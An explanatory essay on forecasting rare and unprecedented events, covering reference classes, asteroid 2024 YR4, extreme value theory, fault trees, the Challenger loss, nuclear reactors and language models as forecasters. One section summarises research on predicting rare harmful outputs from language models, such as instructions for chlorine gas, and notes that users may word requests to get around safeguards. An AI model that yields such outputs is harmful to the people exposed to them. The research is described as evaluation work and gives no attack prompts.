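| Engineers understand every part of a new machine | Inside view | People often predict the results precisely |
| People have done the same kind of task many times but can't foresee every delay | Outside view | Predictions are imprecise and usually too optimistic |
| The process is new, or nobody understands it well | Possibly neither | People can't agree which similarities matter |

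The engineers who first landed people on the Moon had no record of successful landings. Very few ways of putting together metal and fuel produce a working spacecraft, so they had to calculate in advance which designs would work. Plato replies that we trust engineers because their earlier calculations succeeded, and that this trust is itself an outside view. This is a good reply, but it changes the reference class from Moon landings to engineers' calculations, and it doesn't apply when nobody has a record of calculating similar things correctly.

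For new and poorly understood processes, Phaecrinon still prefers to argue about causes, even though he expects very uncertain answers, because two people who disagree about a cause can look for evidence to settle it. Two people with different "self-evident" reference classes may have nothing more to say to each other. Plato points out that this makes the argument easier to conduct without making its conclusion more accurate. Yudkowsky's dialogue ends with this objection and contains no data that could show which of them is right.

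### Do unprecedented catastrophes have a probability?

The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (February 2026) makes the stronger claim that unprecedented catastrophes have no "canonical" probability. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at nearly the same figure given the evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid impact is canonical, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and can keep measuring them. The essay's main example of a non-canonical probability is that of catastrophe from AI.

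The essay starts from the problem in the dam example. If one framework predicts disaster and another predicts safety, but both predict quiet years before the disaster, then observing quiet years leaves the likelihood ratio near 1. The essay calls this "evidential screening" and says that even a thousand years of safe data would not make the priors irrelevant.

How much we can learn from years without a disaster depends on which hypotheses we compare. If the risk of disaster is 1% every year, a thousand quiet years have a probability of about 1 in 23,000, so they would be overwhelming evidence against this hypothesis and in favour of safety. But they would be no evidence against a hypothesis on which the danger begins only later. Other kinds of evidence can help too. We can learn about an asteroid's orbit without seeing it hit the Earth, and frameworks that agree about the quiet years may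 disagree about many other things that people can observe. The essay's theorem *assumes* that the available evidence barely separates the frameworks, so it can't show that this is true of AI or any other actual risk.

The essay then asks how far apart two ideal reasoners could be. It treats a framework as a programming language, and halves the prior of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose that one group of hypotheses gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and another gives 1%. If w is the weight on the high-risk group, the overall probability is:

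w × 90% + (1 − w) × 1%

If the high-risk group's description is one bit shorter in one language and one bit longer in the other, w is 2/3 for one reasoner and 1/3 for the other, and their overall probabilities are 60% and 31%. With a difference of ten bits each way, the probabilities are 90% and 1.1%. The reasoners can therefore disagree widely, but how much depends on the number of bits, which the essay does not estimate for any real pair of frameworks. The general theorem it relies on sets only an upper limit on that number.

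According to the essay, further evidence may not lead the reasoners to agree either, because they may interpret it in opposite ways. If a new AI system finds many serious software flaws, one person may conclude that AI is getting out of control, and another that the scare will lead governments to regulate it. The essay models the gap between their views as a random walk, so the gap may take an extremely long time to close or may never close.

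But it assumes this random walk rather than deriving it from the frameworks. Earlier in its mathematics, both reasoners have the same likelihood ratio for any two specific hypotheses, so the same evidence multiplies their odds between those hypotheses by the same factor. Their odds can move in opposite directions only for broad groups of hypotheses, such as "high risk" and "low risk", when the two reasoners distribute probability differently within each group. Disagreement about whether scares lead to regulation is also partly about history, which people can study.

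Permanent disagreement also conflicts with a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Roughly, if two people agree on which events have zero probability, each should be certain that their forecasts will converge as they see more data. The essay's ideal reasoners meet this condition because their priors for any hypothesis differ by at most a fixed factor. They could disagree forever only if one of them gave zero probability to something the other thought possible, a case the essay mentions in a footnote. But the theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so the catastrophe could come first.

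The essay's other main argument is about defining an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some people do. No simulation that stops after a finite time can prove that a loss is permanent, since humanity might recover one step later. Any computer program that sorts simulated futures into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" must therefore get some of them wrong. The essay links this to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for every program.

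An event can have an exact probability even if no finite simulation can confirm that it happens. For example, a gambler who starts with $1, bets $1 at a time and wins 60% of the bets has exactly a 1/3 chance of never going broke. The essay proves that a sorting program cannot be perfect, but the minimum error it establishes halves with each additional bit of complexity in the program, so that error may be far too small to matter. Forecasters can also choose another definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves surveys several in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and a question such as whether fewer than a million people will be alive on 1 January 2100 can be answered on that date.

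The essay ends by suggesting that people with rival frameworks look for an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and agree in advance what it would mean if it happened. Sustained transmission between humans, for example, has to come before a new pandemic. If one framework gives such a precursor a 20% chance each year and the other gives it 1%, ten years without it would favour the second framework by more than 8 to 1, even though the catastrophe itself had never happened. If no such precursor exists, the most honest forecast may be a range, like the 0.1% to 26% for the dam.

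### Why a weak record can still be worth using

All of these objections have a limit, because every forecast from experience assumes that something will stay the same. We expect the sun to rise because the laws of motion predict it, but Russell points out that we trust those laws because they have held so far. The future has always turned out to resemble the past, but that doesn't show that it will continue to, because our evidence covers only what Russell calls "past futures".

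An engineer's model of a dam also relies on the past, because it assumes that concrete will behave as it did in earlier tests. The laws of motion still have an advantage over a count of sunrises, because they have passed many more kinds of test. They also explain some exceptions to simpler rules. For example, they explain both why most unsupported objects fall and why a balloon rises.

The objection that the process might change applies to every forecast, so it gives no special reason to distrust any one of them. It becomes serious when someone can name a relevant change, such as water rising above the mark or a government adopting a new policy.

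A poor estimate may be the best one available, but it can also be worse than a guess that ignores the reference class. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato imagines someone who has only ever watched humans sleep and has to guess how long a cat will. Plato says eight hours may be a bad guess, but there is nothing better to go on. Cats usually sleep for at least 12 hours a day, so someone who ignored humans and guessed half the day would have come closer. One example proves little more than that this can happen.

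Plato's best argument is that people are bad at judging what makes their own case special. Phaecrinon thinks a textbook will obviously take longer than planned, whereas Christmas shopping is more predictable. Plato replies that Phaecrinon knows this only from hindsight. The first person to write a textbook might have expected to finish early, reasoning that shops are full of unpredictable crowds while writing is entirely under the author's control.

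We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give such a plea. Suppose that 5% of software projects have some feature that will keep them on schedule. If 90% of the managers of those projects say their project is different, and 60% of all other managers say the same, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Hearing a manager say it raises the probability that the project has such a feature from 5% to about 7%. The ratio would be much higher if the manager could point to something that ordinary projects rarely have, such as a finished and tested version of the software.

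## Can the probability of an unseen event be worked out from its causes?

Two mechanisms both predicted the dam's uneventful record, so the record could not be used to tell which was correct. Sometimes, though, people understand a mechanism well enough to calculate the probability of an event that nobody has seen. Astronomers do this for asteroid impacts, and engineers do it for accidents in new machines. They count more frequent events, such as small impacts or pump failures, and use the counts to estimate the probability of the rare event. The estimate depends on the assumptions that connect the frequent events to the rare one.

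### Large and small asteroids

Nobody in recorded history has seen an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hit the Earth, but small ones arrive all the time. Asteroids collide and break into fragments, so there are far more small ones than large ones. Their numbers roughly follow a power law, which means that multiplying the diameter by some factor always divides the frequency by a fixed amount. In round numbers:

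impacts per year by asteroids at least D metres wide ≈ (D/4)^(−2.7)

This gives one impact a year by an asteroid at least 4 metres wide, one every 1,500 years at 60 metres and one every 1.5 billion years at 10 kilometres. The European Space Agency (ESA) gives a roughly similar rate for asteroids about 60 metres wide, one impact every few thousand years, in a briefing quoted by the radio station Q107.

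The figure for 10 kilometres is much less certain because it depends on extending the relation much further. If the exponent were 2.5 instead of 2.7, the wait would fall from 1,500 years to 870 at 60 metres, but from 1.5 billion years to 310 million at 10 kilometres. Astronomers therefore also count craters on the Moon and look for large asteroids with telescopes.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The power law describes the risk from all asteroids together. For a single known asteroid, astronomers can calculate the risk from its path. They work out which orbits fit their observations, use the laws of gravity to project those orbits forward, and add up the probabilities of those that hit Earth.

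A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, and some of its possible orbits hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 27 January 2025 the probability of an impact passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The later figures come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), with the date of the 2.3% estimate from The Washington Times (2025):

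| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Just over 1% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| A few days later | 0.004% |

The 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an asteroid of this size or larger. ESA's own estimate peaked at 2.8% and had fallen to 0.001% by 25 February, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

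The asteroid did not change course in those weeks. New observations shrank the region where it might be on the day, so the Earth took up a growing share of that region (ESA, 2025). Suppose the region is a line 1,000,000 kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth covers about 12,700 kilometres of that line, so the chance of an impact is 1.3%. If new observations cut the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If further observations leave the Earth off the line, the chance falls to zero.

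The rise in the forecast was no reason to expect a further rise. When the line is 1,000,000 kilometres long, there is about a 40% chance that the shorter line will include the Earth. The forecast therefore has a 40% chance of rising to 3.2% and a 60% chance of falling to zero, which average to the original 1.3%. Even when the forecast peaked at 3.1%, there was about a 97% chance that the asteroid would miss the Earth.

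A forecaster could have reached a similar conclusion from earlier scares. In 2004 a much larger asteroid, Apophis, briefly had a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth, and astronomers later ruled that impact out. But a forecaster who always predicts a false alarm will be wrong about the asteroid that does hit. If the calculations are right, about 1 in 32 asteroids that reach a 3.1% chance of impact will hit unless someone deflects them, so a short run of false alarms is no reason to distrust the calculations.

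Astronomers took longer to rule out an impact on the Moon. NASA's estimate of that risk rose from 0.8% to 1.7% in February 2025 and later reached 4.3%. By then, only the James Webb Space Telescope could still see the asteroid. NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact after using Webb to observe the asteroid twice in February 2026, and now expects it to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon. The asteroid poses no significant risk to the Earth for the next century. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues estimate in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that the asteroid is about 60 metres wide.

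### Extrapolating into the tail

Few dangers are as predictable as an orbit. Nobody can calculate when a river will next flood, so forecasters fit a curve to recorded floods and extend it into the tail, the range of very large and rare events.

Suppose a river rises more than 1 metre above its banks once a year on average, and more than 2 metres once every ten years. At least three kinds of curve fit these facts:

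| Height of flood | Power law | Exponential | Curve with a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | Every year | Every year | Every year |
| 2 metres | Every 10 years | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| 4 metres | Every 100 years | Every 1,000 years | Never |
| 8 metres | Every 1,000 years | Every 10 million years | Never |

Under the power law, floods become ten times rarer each time the height doubles, while under the exponential curve they become ten times rarer with each extra metre. The last curve stops at about 2.5 metres, which might be right if water reaching that height spills over a wide plain. Twenty years of records would include only about two floods above 2 metres, far too few to show which curve is right.

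Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, narrows the options. Averages of many independent values usually follow a bell curve, whatever the values themselves look like. Similarly, the largest values usually follow one of three types of distribution. For the amount y by which an event exceeds some high threshold, one formula covers all three:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

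Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no event can exceed the threshold by more than −σ/ξ. The three flood curves have ξ values of 0.30, 0 and −0.5.

The theory does not give the value of ξ, so forecasters must estimate it from the few largest events on record. They must also assume that the record reaches far enough into the tail for the formula to apply, and that future extremes will come from the same process as past ones. A dam bursting upstream would violate that last assumption, and none of the three curves would help predict the resulting flood.

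### Rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied extreme value theory to a problem where the answers could be checked. Before releasing an AI model, a company might test it on a thousand requests, but users may then send it billions. Suppose the company tries 900 requests for dangerous information, such as how to make chlorine gas, and the model never provides it. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 300, or 300 failures in 90,000 such requests.

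A language model's answers vary at random, so a request that fails to get the information once may succeed on another try. Jones and colleagues therefore measured how *likely* each request was to succeed. This gave them a number for every request, even when none had succeeded yet. They fitted a line to the ten highest values, after putting them on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended it to larger numbers of requests. The invented figures below follow the kind of pattern they assumed:

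| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 |

In this example, the probability becomes its square root each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Someone who had tested 1,000 requests could use this pattern to predict that 100,000 requests would include a much more dangerous one.

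Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the most dangerous request were that close, and 34% were too low. They also fitted a bell curve to all the values on the same scale, and 72% of those forecasts were too low. The ordinary requests had too much influence on the curve's shape, although only the extreme ones mattered.

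An error of a factor of ten is fairly good for an event that never occurred in the test, though it would be large for a common one. But the conditions were favourable. The test requests came from the same source as those Jones and colleagues were trying to predict, whereas real users may change their requests to get around a model's safeguards. The largest samples were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests that a popular model receives.

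### Fault trees

A new machine may have no record of accidents, large or small, but engineers often know how reliable its parts are. They can use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the combinations of failures that would cause it. They add the probabilities of two unlikely failures if either would be enough to cause the accident, and multiply them if both have to happen.

Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main pump and its backup pump both fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. We can multiply these chances to get 1 in a million, even if nobody has ever seen both pumps fail. But this assumes the failures are independent. If a tenth of pump failures are due to floods that disable both pumps, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times as high. In 2011 a tsunami flooded backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and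 three reactors melted down.

The other weakness of a fault tree is that engineers can include only the failures they think of. Leaving one out has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero.

### The space shuttle

In the early 1980s, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

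A base rate suggested otherwise. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two such rockets as boosters, so even with special care the boosters alone would cause a failure in about 1 flight in 50.

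NASA officials replied that the record came from uncrewed rockets and that a crewed vehicle had to be more reliable. They were disputing the reference class but had no comparable record of crewed boosters to support their side. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Harry Jones describes a shuttle risk study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, which NASA replaced with an assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. A fault tree built on such inputs would greatly underestimate the risk even if the multiplication were correct.

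Officials made a similar mistake with the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Hot gas had eroded some rings on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. Tests showed a ring failed only when a cut was as deep as the full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Officials also had a formula for predicting the erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to data, and actual erosion was sometimes twice the prediction. On 28 January 1986 NASA launched *Challenger* in much colder weather than on any earlier flight. An O-ring failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

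This was the 25th shuttle flight. A first loss on that flight was almost 800 times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and by 2011 it had lost two of its 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience and a detailed risk model to recalculate the risk at each stage of the program. The risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). By the end it was about 1 in 90, according to a news report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of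 tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011).

The risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not fixed the main dangers. It fell sharply only after events such as the two accidents had revealed them. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam, because more debris then hit the shuttle. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* therefore did not show that the shuttle was safe. Even at a constant risk of 1 in 12 per flight, 24 successes in a row would have had a 12% chance of happening.

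These recalculated figures rely on hindsight. To estimate what a careful analyst could have known before *Challenger*, Benjamin and colleagues removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. That left about one-fifth of the full risk, so even a detailed model with honest inputs would have missed the rest.

### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scale risk model of its kind, estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with the three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. If the prediction had been right for all the world's reactors, the chance of three or more accidents in that many reactor-years would have been about 4%.

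In their view, only Fukushima involved a kind of failure that analysts already knew how to model. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, a possibility the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators took the kind of dangerous actions that risk models did not yet cover.

The observed rate also depends on what one counts. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, compare several published estimates. Some count Fukushima as one accident and others as three, and some include damage to early experimental reactors:

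| Reference class | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors, counting less severe accidents | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

Siu and colleagues reject all such rates as a basis for regulating a particular plant, because reactors differ in design and location, and many have become safer since Three Mile Island. Risk models of individual US plants give a chance of an accident from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with an average of 1 in 20,000. The American record doesn't contradict that average, which implies a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years.

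For the newest reactor designs, models put the probability of an accident between 1 in 25 million and 1 in 500,000 per year. By the rule of three, supporting even the higher figure would take 1.5 million reactor-years without an accident, about 100 times the world's total experience when Siu and colleagues wrote. In practice, such figures therefore depend almost entirely on the model.

In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) think risk models are weak at estimating the overall level of risk and recommend combining them with statistics. Models are more useful for comparisons. An engineer can test whether another generator would help by running the same model with and without it, and many of the model's errors will affect both results equally.

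Benjamin and colleagues suggest correcting a new system's calculated risk based on how far earlier calculations fell short. They estimate that the true early risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, 4 to 10 times for reactors and 3 times for the American Atlas rocket. For the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older model, the two were about equal. This is an outside view whose reference class is risk estimates instead of accidents. But the class contains only a few projects, and the correction could be anything from none to a factor of ten.

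### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the possibility of error. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. A report that calculates the risk gives only P(X | A), the probability if its own argument is sound. The total is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

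Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and that, if it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more precise calculation would hardly change the total. If the report had instead put the risk at 10%, the same possibility of a flaw would have made almost no difference.

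Scientists may make serious mistakes in more than 1 in 1,000 arguments. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves out something important or someone makes a slip in the calculation. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

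An error could also mean that the true risk is *lower*. That matters when the calculated risk is moderate, but if it is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower. Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument helps, in reply to the objection that the formula makes every low estimate worthless because no argument is completely certain. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, that would bring the total down to about two in a billion. As with the two pumps, however, multiplying is valid only if the arguments do not share a weakness. NASA and ESA calculated the risk from 2024 YR4 separately, but they used the same laws of gravity and many of the same observations.

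The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make that thing dangerous. If the reader in the example put this chance at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total probability of catastrophe would be only two in a billion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Nobody can be that sure an argument is correct. Suppose there was a one in a billion chance that the argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was. The probability of disaster would then be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but at least 10²² times as high as Mangano's figure.

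A relevant base rate can supply the probability to use if an estimate worked out from causes is wrong. Someone who heard the shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 could have used the 1 in 50 from the booster record in case the managers were wrong. Giving the managers a 90% chance of being right would have produced an estimate of about 1 in 500. A 50% chance would have produced 1 in 100, the same as the engineers' estimate.

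## How accurate are forecasts that start from base rates?

For the space shuttle, the booster record gave a better idea of the risk than the managers' figure. But a method can be right once by luck. Kahneman's curriculum team took eight years, close to the seven to ten that comparable teams had taken, and he attributes the match to luck. To find out how well base rates work, researchers have to compare many forecasts with what happened. They have done this for student assignments, building projects, world politics and language models.

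### The planning fallacy

Fox, the curriculum expert on Kahneman's team, told the others that 40% of comparable teams had never finished. The members argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of optimism the planning fallacy. People underestimate the time and cost of their own plans, even when they know that similar plans have overrun.

The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the best-known experiments in 1994. They asked 37 students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 49 days.

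The same researchers then used a shorter computer assignment to test ways of correcting the students' optimism. Asking students to recall how earlier assignments had gone made little difference. Their predictions stopped being too optimistic only when they also had to explain how that experience applied to the new assignment. Fox, too, did not apply what he knew from experience when he made his first estimate.

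*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a related experiment on new college students. On average they expected to do better than 84% of their peers, which can't be true of a whole group. Other students first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, which both groups already knew. Their average prediction was 20% lower but still too high.

### Reference class forecasting

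Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for planners:

- Find a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new one.
- Work out how the results in that class were distributed, for example how far each project went over budget.
- Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate.

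In 2004 the British government adopted the method for large transport projects. Under its guidance, a planner willing to accept a 50% risk of going over budget added 15% to the estimated cost of a road. To reduce that risk to 20%, the planner added 32%, so a road estimated at £100 million received a budget of £132 million.

The figures for past projects come from a database that Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, describes as the largest of its kind. It covers 20 countries and 70 years. The last two columns below, calculated from his averages and standard deviations, give the typical error (the root mean square) as a percentage of the original estimate:

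| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Typical error of the original estimates | Typical error after adding the average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 59% | 38% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 71% | 62% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 36% | 30% |

Adding the average overrun to an estimate removes the bias, but projects of the same type vary so much that most of the error remains. Rail estimates improve by about a third, and bridge and tunnel estimates by only an eighth. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because the correction is calculated from the same projects it is tested on.

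Nine in ten projects went over budget, and estimates did not improve in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that if the errors were honest mistakes, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and planners would learn from them. He blames optimism and, where projects compete for money, deliberate understatement. Critics such as the engineering researcher Peter Love reply that he measures overruns from the decision to build, so a project that later grows in scope counts as underestimated.

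### Does it beat ordinary estimates?

Flyvbjerg's database shows how poor ordinary estimates were, but it doesn't show that reference class forecasts are good, because none of the several hundred forecasts he had reviewed by 2006 used the method.

One early reference class forecast was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million, and the forecast gave an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million. The line that opened in 2014, on a different route, cost £776 million. Inflation and the change of route make the comparison rough, but the reference class forecast seems to have been closer than the promoters' estimate, though still much too low.

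A better test needs many projects. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from completed projects to compare reference class forecasting with two common alternatives: computer simulation of a project's tasks and extrapolation from its progress so far. The reference class forecasts were the most accurate for both cost and time.

The method's accuracy depends on the choice of reference class. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) tested several ways of choosing one, using data on 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company, a computer selected similar companies from earlier years and used their later sales growth as the forecast. Such a forecast is calibrated if a tenth of the results fall in each tenth of the predicted range. Past growth and changes in past profit margins were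 good measures for identifying similar companies. Condensing a larger set of financial measures into a few combined ones improved the results by another 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast extended.

Few planners have 21,808 past cases, and Theising has to assume that the causes of sales growth work much the same way from one period to the next.

### Fat tails and "unique" projects

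An average can also hide the largest overruns, which matter most. By 2011 Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier had collected data on 1,471 IT projects, which went over budget by an average of 27%. But one in six went over by an average of 200%, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

A manager with records of ten such projects would have a 16% chance of finding no disasters among them, and might then conclude that IT projects usually stay within budget. In later work on more than 5,000 IT projects, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that overruns follow a power law, so one new disaster can change the average overrun, even in a long record. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past.

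Managers often reject a reference class because they think their project is unique. In a sample of 219 projects, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that the more unique managers thought their project was, the worse it tended to do. This may be because such managers ignore useful precedents, or because unusual projects are harder, in which case the managers were partly right.

Flyvbjerg distinguishes projects that are new to the people building them from projects that use new technology. A city building its first metro has no experience of its own, but it can learn from dozens of other cities. He expects the outside view to help most in cases like this, and admits that a reference class is harder to find when the technology is new.

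### Training forecasters

Political events are a harder test because they are less alike than railways. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, with questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a short course in probability.

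The organisers measured accuracy by the Brier score, a measure of squared error in which lower is better. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) adds up the squared errors for both possible answers, so someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. Most researchers who test language models count only one answer, which halves the score.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved scores in every tournament, by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth.

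The course taught people to look for comparison classes, average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. To see which lessons mattered, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters in the fourth year to tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly linked to better scores in their main analysis.

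That link is suggestive, but the principles weren't randomly assigned. People may have ticked "comparison classes" mostly on questions that were easier because they had obvious precedents. The same analysis linked post-mortems, in which forecasters review what went wrong, to worse scores, probably because people hold them after bad forecasts.

In the first year, a third group took a different course, on questioning assumptions, identifying causes and imagining best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, about as much as those of the group that learned about base rates. The experiments are therefore good evidence that brief training helps, but weaker evidence that learning about base rates is the reason.

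### Telling language models to use base rates

Researchers can isolate the effect of a single instruction much more easily with a language model, because they can ask it the same question again with one sentence changed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability, using 100 questions and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

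The two most helpful additions were both about base rates. Asking the models in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur lowered the Brier score by 0.014. Telling them to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust lowered the score by 0.011. These gains are small, given that the models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

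The gains may also be due to chance. Neither was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both were significant in a simpler test, but that test treated four models' answers to the same question as independent. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two instructions in a second study, which added two models trained to reason at length, and the gain shrank to 0.004.

Asking the models for Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts clearly worse, by 0.030. Their answers were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, instead of 13, but were no more accurate.

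The earlier paper *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 model with instructions based on the habits of successful human forecasters. The model did not consistently beat Google employees who had bet on the same events. It tended to predict that events would not happen, and most of them didn't, so it could score well without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 80% of questions resolve "no", someone who answers 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16 without reading any of them. The paper therefore also scored the "yes" and "no" questions separately and averaged the two results.

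*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses this kind of constant forecast as a benchmark for six models, which were given only the text of 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. On the later half of the questions, the constant forecast scored 0.216, which means that about 32% of them had the less common outcome. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of 11% to 15%. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, did worse than the constant forecast.

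Those Claude scores may be slightly too good. Li and colleagues started the later questions at the end of June 2025 so that the models could not have seen the answers, but by the dates they list, three of the four models had training data from after that point. The exception, Opus 4.1, had the best score, so leaked answers are probably not the main explanation. The benchmark, however, had an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known the 32% in advance. All of these models are also some way behind the newest ones, and would probably have done better with access to the web.

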